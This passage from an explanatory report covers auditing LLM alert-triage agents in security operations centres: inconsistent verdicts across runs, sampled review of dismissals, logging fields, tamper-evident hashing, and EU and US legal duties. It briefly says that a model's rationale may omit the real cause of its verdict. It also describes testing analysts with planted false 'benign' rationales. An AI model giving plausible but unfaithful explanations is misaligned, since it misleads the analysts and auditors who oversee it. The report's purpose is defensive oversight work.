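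*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also studied inconsistency, but within a single response. In its controlled experiment, people received answers whose explanations sometimes contradicted themselves. In an earlier part of the study, one participant said they trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. Neither study involved security alerts.

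If a SOC runs a model five times on the same alert and shows only that three runs returned "benign", analysts could read this as a majority in favour of closing the alert. It would be more useful to show what the other two runs found, such as a connection to an unknown address, and to require a review. Even if all five runs agree, the screen should not present this as proof that the verdict is right.

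Analysts may also ignore the warning. In the university study, they deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports before filing them, often with good reason, because they knew things the assistant didn't. They also restarted 14 tickets, usually with different instructions, so they were already comparing runs informally. An experiment could give analysts the same borderline alerts with one verdict, with five verdicts, or with five verdicts and the evidence on which they differ. Thurner and colleagues call for a related experiment that varies the reasoning, citations and confidence shown to junior and senior analysts under time pressure.

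### Giving dismissals a stronger review

The results from Microsoft and the university SOC both suggest that analysts need the most help with benign verdicts. Many practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews wanted models to lean towards false alarms for this reason. That would reduce wrong dismissals, but it would not make analysts better at spotting the rest.

A SOC that can't review every dismissal could send analysts a random sample without the model's verdict or rationale, mixed with other alerts so that analysts can't easily tell which ones the model dismissed. It could sample more heavily from alerts about important systems and from those where a search failed or the runs gave different verdicts. Analysts would then spend their time examining the evidence afresh. Microsoft's results suggest that this would catch more attacks than showing analysts the verdict and asking them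 to confirm it, though it would also produce more false alarms.

The SOC can measure how well its reviews work by repeating Bono's method on a small scale. It would take alerts from known attacks, attach a false "benign" verdict and a rationale that supports it, and add a few to the normal queue each week. Staff would need to know about the tests, and someone would have to step in before an analyst's response affected real systems. If analysts missed 23 of 50 planted attacks, the miss rate would be 46%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The SOC could then change the screen, for example by moving the verdict below the evidence, and see whether analysts missed fewer of the next 50.

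## Keeping records that an auditor can use

An auditor who looks into the 02:10 alert six months later depends on what the SOC saved that night.

### Records, reruns and recomputed verdicts

"Replaying" a decision can mean running the model again or recomputing the verdict from saved results. An auditor may need to do neither if the record of what happened is good enough. Rerunning the model, recomputing the verdict and reading the record require different data and prove different things.

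A record contains what the system received, did and returned. An auditor can use it to judge whether the evidence available at the time justified closing an alert, even if the model no longer exists. But the auditor has to trust that the software recorded everything correctly, and can't learn from one record what the model would have done on another run.

An auditor can check a recorded verdict by sending the saved input to the same model again. On a deterministic server, an identical output confirms that the verdict came from that model and input. Most commercial services are not deterministic, so reruns give the auditor only a sample of the possible verdicts. Suppose the recorded verdict is "benign" and 20 reruns all return "malicious". The model could still have up to a 14% chance of returning "benign", so the original may have been an unlikely result. The provider may also have changed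 the model, or someone may have edited the record.

Rerunning many alerts is more informative than rerunning one. If the SOC originally measured a two-run flip rate of 10%, and the auditor reruns 100 similar alerts once each, about ten verdicts should differ from the records. If 30 differ, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the auditor should ask what has changed.

Rerunning an agent also requires its saved search results. If the agent writes a new query during the rerun, there is no saved result for it. The auditor then needs a copy of the logs as they stood during the original run, or has to stop the rerun at that point.

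Ordinary code can recompute a verdict from saved intermediate results without a model, as Choi did with MARS. For the 02:10 alert, the code could apply the SOC's rule for closing such alerts to the saved register entry and file comparison. A matching verdict proves that the SOC applied the rule correctly, but not that the saved facts were true.

### A sample record for the 02:10 alert

This invented record assumes that the SOC runs its own model and has connected the change register to its agent.

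| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Alert | Time (02:10:14), name and version of the detection rule, and the full log entry with the complete encoded command |
| Prompts | The exact text of all seven requests to the model, including instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results |
| Model and server | Model name and version, hash of the model file, versions of the tokenizer and server software, GPU type and number, deterministic mode on |
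| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, seed 11, limit of 4,000 output tokens |
| Tool call 1 | Decode the command. Succeeded: it downloads one file from the rollout server |
| Tool call 2 | Search for programs started on the laptop since 01:40. Succeeded: 14 entries, with a full copy of each |
| Tool call 3 | Search for connections from the laptop to outside addresses since 02:10. Succeeded: no entries. Newest firewall entry in the SIEM: 02:06 |
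| Tool call 4 | Ask a reputation service about the download address. Failed: no reply after ten seconds |
| Tool call 5 | Look up the laptop in the change register. Succeeded: one approved rollout from 01:00 to 04:00, with a copy of the entry |
| Tool call 6 | Compare the downloaded file with the approved installer. Succeeded: they match |
| Raw output | Everything the model returned, ending with "benign" and a rationale that cites calls 5 and 6 |
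| Verdict | "Benign", as the software read it from the raw output. Version 4 of the closing rule allowed closure |
| Human action | Analyst 17 opened the alert at 02:14, viewed the results of calls 5 and 6, and closed it at 02:16 |
| Protection against tampering | Record number, hash of this record and hash of the previous one |

The third tool call shows why a record needs more than "no results". The newest firewall entry was four minutes older than the alert, so the search could not have found a connection made after the download. An auditor who saw only an empty result might conclude that the laptop had made no connections.

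The raw output and the verdict need separate entries because software extracts the verdict from the model's text. If the model writes "not benign" and the software looks for the word "benign", it will record the wrong verdict, and an auditor will be able to find the mistake only by reading the raw output.

A SOC that uses a commercial model can't record the hash of the model file or the type of GPU. It should write "not available" in those fields so that the auditor doesn't think the data was lost. It should also save any model name returned with each response, because some services pass refused requests to another model.

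If the SOC buys a finished triage product, it needs to find out which of these fields it can export. The product's "audit log" may contain only logins and settings changes, which help investigate staff but not check a verdict. Before signing a contract, the SOC could run a test alert, make one search fail on purpose, and ask someone outside the team to reconstruct the decision from the exported record.

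A single missing item can defeat a check even when the rest of the record is complete:

| Check | Missing item | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | A copy of the register entry from that night | If IT edited the entry the next morning, the auditor sees facts that the agent didn't have |
| Reading the record | The analyst's actions | The auditor can't tell whether anyone reviewed the verdict |
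| Rerunning the model | The exact prompt | The auditor has to rebuild it and may include part of the command that the original software cut off |
| Rerunning the model | The GPU type or server software | A different output could come from rounding, a changed model or an edited record |
| Recomputing the verdict | The version of the rule | A newer rule may give a different verdict, as it did for about half of the labels when Choi changed the scoring policy |
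| Recomputing the verdict | The evidence behind each fact | The calculation matches, but nobody can check whether its inputs were true |

### Using hashes to reveal tampering

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. To protect a series of records, the software includes the previous hash in each calculation:

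H_n = hash(H_(n−1), R_n)

Here R_n is the content of record n, and H_n is its hash. If someone changes "malicious" to "benign" in record 500, that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An administrator with full access could edit the record and recalculate all the later hashes. To prevent this, the SOC can send the latest hash every hour to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The administrator can then change only the past hour's records undetected.

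Hashes can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, since a rationale that describes a rollout that never happened also gets a valid hash. Hashes also can't reveal an alert that the software never recorded, so the auditor should compare the number of records with the number of alerts in the SIEM.

### Storage and privacy

Text takes little storage space. AIDA, the multi-role agent described earlier, used about 37,000 tokens per alert. At roughly four bytes per token, a SOC that handles 20,000 alerts a day would store about 3 gigabytes daily, or 540 gigabytes in six months. Copies of search results that never reached the model would add to this.

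Saving the model's activations would take far more storage. With a small model such as Gemma-2-2b, a 1,000-token alert produces about 120 megabytes of activations, so 20,000 alerts a day would produce 2.4 terabytes. It makes more sense to save the input and recompute the activations for the few alerts that need them.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage. The records contain names, email addresses, browsing activity and sometimes passwords that someone typed into a command. They would also help an attacker learn what the SOC looks for. Removing names from the saved prompt changes the input, so a rerun may produce a different verdict. The SOC can instead encrypt the original and limit who can read it, or replace names with codes before the model receives them. Using codes lets a rerun use the same input, but the model might miss a clue, such as an account name that shows the account belongs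 to an automated service.

The SOC could keep complete records for a fixed period, then delete the contents and keep only the hashes, verdicts and version numbers. The chain of hashes would still work, but nobody could check the evidence. Someone could guess the contents of a short, predictable record and confirm the guess by comparing hashes, so the software should add a random value to each record before hashing it and delete that value along with the contents.

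### Are SOC tools "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Most alert-triage tools are probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example from the European Commission is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Recital 55, in the Act's introductory text, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. According to the law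 firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction.

An electricity company's tool for judging PowerShell alerts should be outside this category, but because of the word "solely", a tool that also watches for dangerous equipment temperatures may not be.

The rules for regulated products are less clear. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. The 2026 amendment has since specified that a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component without that purpose can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger them. It is unclear how much of the earlier interpretation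 survives, but the uncertainty affects device makers more than a SOC that runs a triage agent on ordinary servers.

A SOC tool is most likely to become high-risk through employee monitoring. Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and the cybersecurity exclusion in Recital 55 concerns only critical infrastructure. A tool that classifies commands as malicious or benign probably isn't in this category, but one that gives each employee an insider-threat score may well be. An organisation that starts using an ordinary triage tool to evaluate its staff could also take on the legal duties of the tool's provider.

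High-risk systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. A SOC that relies on the exemption therefore needs a dated history of its model versions.

Every organisation that uses AI professionally is already required to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level. For a SOC, this could include teaching analysts that a model's verdicts can change between runs and that its rationale may omit the real cause.

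### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the AI Act doesn't specify which data most systems have to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out.

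Official standards could fill this gap, but most are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A SOC therefore has no official list of fields to record.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty under Article 26. Six months may be too short for a SOC, because an auditor could start reviewing the 02:10 alert just after its record has been deleted.

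*Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by the security vendor FireTail, argues that scheduled exports and manually triggered recordings don't satisfy Article 12. This is a reasonable reading of "automatic", but Article 12 doesn't mention exports. A system that records events as they happen and exports copies each night should be more likely to comply than one that creates its only record at night.

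Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and to explain how to collect and read the logs where relevant. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. An analyst who sees only "benign, 95%" would struggle to do any of this.

None of these articles requires a system to return the same output twice for the same input. Article 15 comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But Pinhanez and colleagues found that a model's accuracy can stay almost constant while many of its individual answers change, so a system can perform consistently without repeating its outputs.

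Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer that suspended someone because of an insider-threat score would have to give reasons but would not have to reproduce the score. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the Annex III classification starts to apply.

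### When a decision locks out or accuses a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply whether or not a tool is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Isolating a laptop for ten minutes probably isn't significant enough, but suspending its owner for suspected data theft could be. When an organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

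A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an analyst approves every verdict. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A SOC might face a similar argument if its analysts approved each suspension within three seconds. The human-action entry in the sample record would help show whether the analyst examined the evidence.

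When Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A SOC would have to test any such explanation of a language model's output before giving it. A plausible rationale that omits the real cause may not meet the court's standard, although neither case involved a language model or a SOC.

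### US guidance on logs and explanations

*SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary for most private companies. It says that audit records should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. It also calls for protecting the records against unauthorised changes. These controls fit the sample record well, but a SOC has to decide for itself to treat the exact prompt and the sampling settings as part of "what happened".

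NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. The third principle is close to faithfulness. The fourth is that a system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. A system could follow all four without producing exactly the same output each time.

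### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

US federal courts have no special rule for AI output. If an expert witness relies on it, the judge applies Rule 702, which tests whether expert testimony is reliable. It is less clear what happens when the witness is a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer, as a junior analyst using a triage agent might.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. Anyone offering AI output at trial without an expert witness would have to show that the output came from sufficient data and reliable methods. Normally an expert would have to explain the system to the judge beforehand, though in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough.

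The draft's explanatory note says judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". The word "or" suggests that the output would not have to be exactly reproducible if it can be audited. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the system's method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome that finding by describing the system's training and showing a low error rate.

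Variation between runs could still damage a legal case. The note suggests an opponent might challenge AI output by pointing to earlier inconsistencies. If the agent classified the 02:10 alert as malicious in three runs and benign in two, a lawyer could cite the inconsistency to challenge whichever verdict the other side presented.

The proposal has stalled. Some public commenters on an earlier draft argued that there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence without expert testimony was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee overseeing the process sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than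 three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The advisory committee is also keeping a draft rule on fabricated evidence in reserve. It would require anyone who claims that generative AI fabricated an item to first present evidence for the claim. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. A hash sent to an outside auditor before the dispute began would be useful evidence that a SOC's log is authentic. But authenticity is only part of the test. Furman notes that a genuine computer record can still contain an unreliable result.

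A SOC may avoid much of this argument by presenting the underlying evidence instead of the model's verdict. To defend closing the 02:10 alert, it could produce the original log entry, the approved change and the file comparison, and call a witness to explain them.
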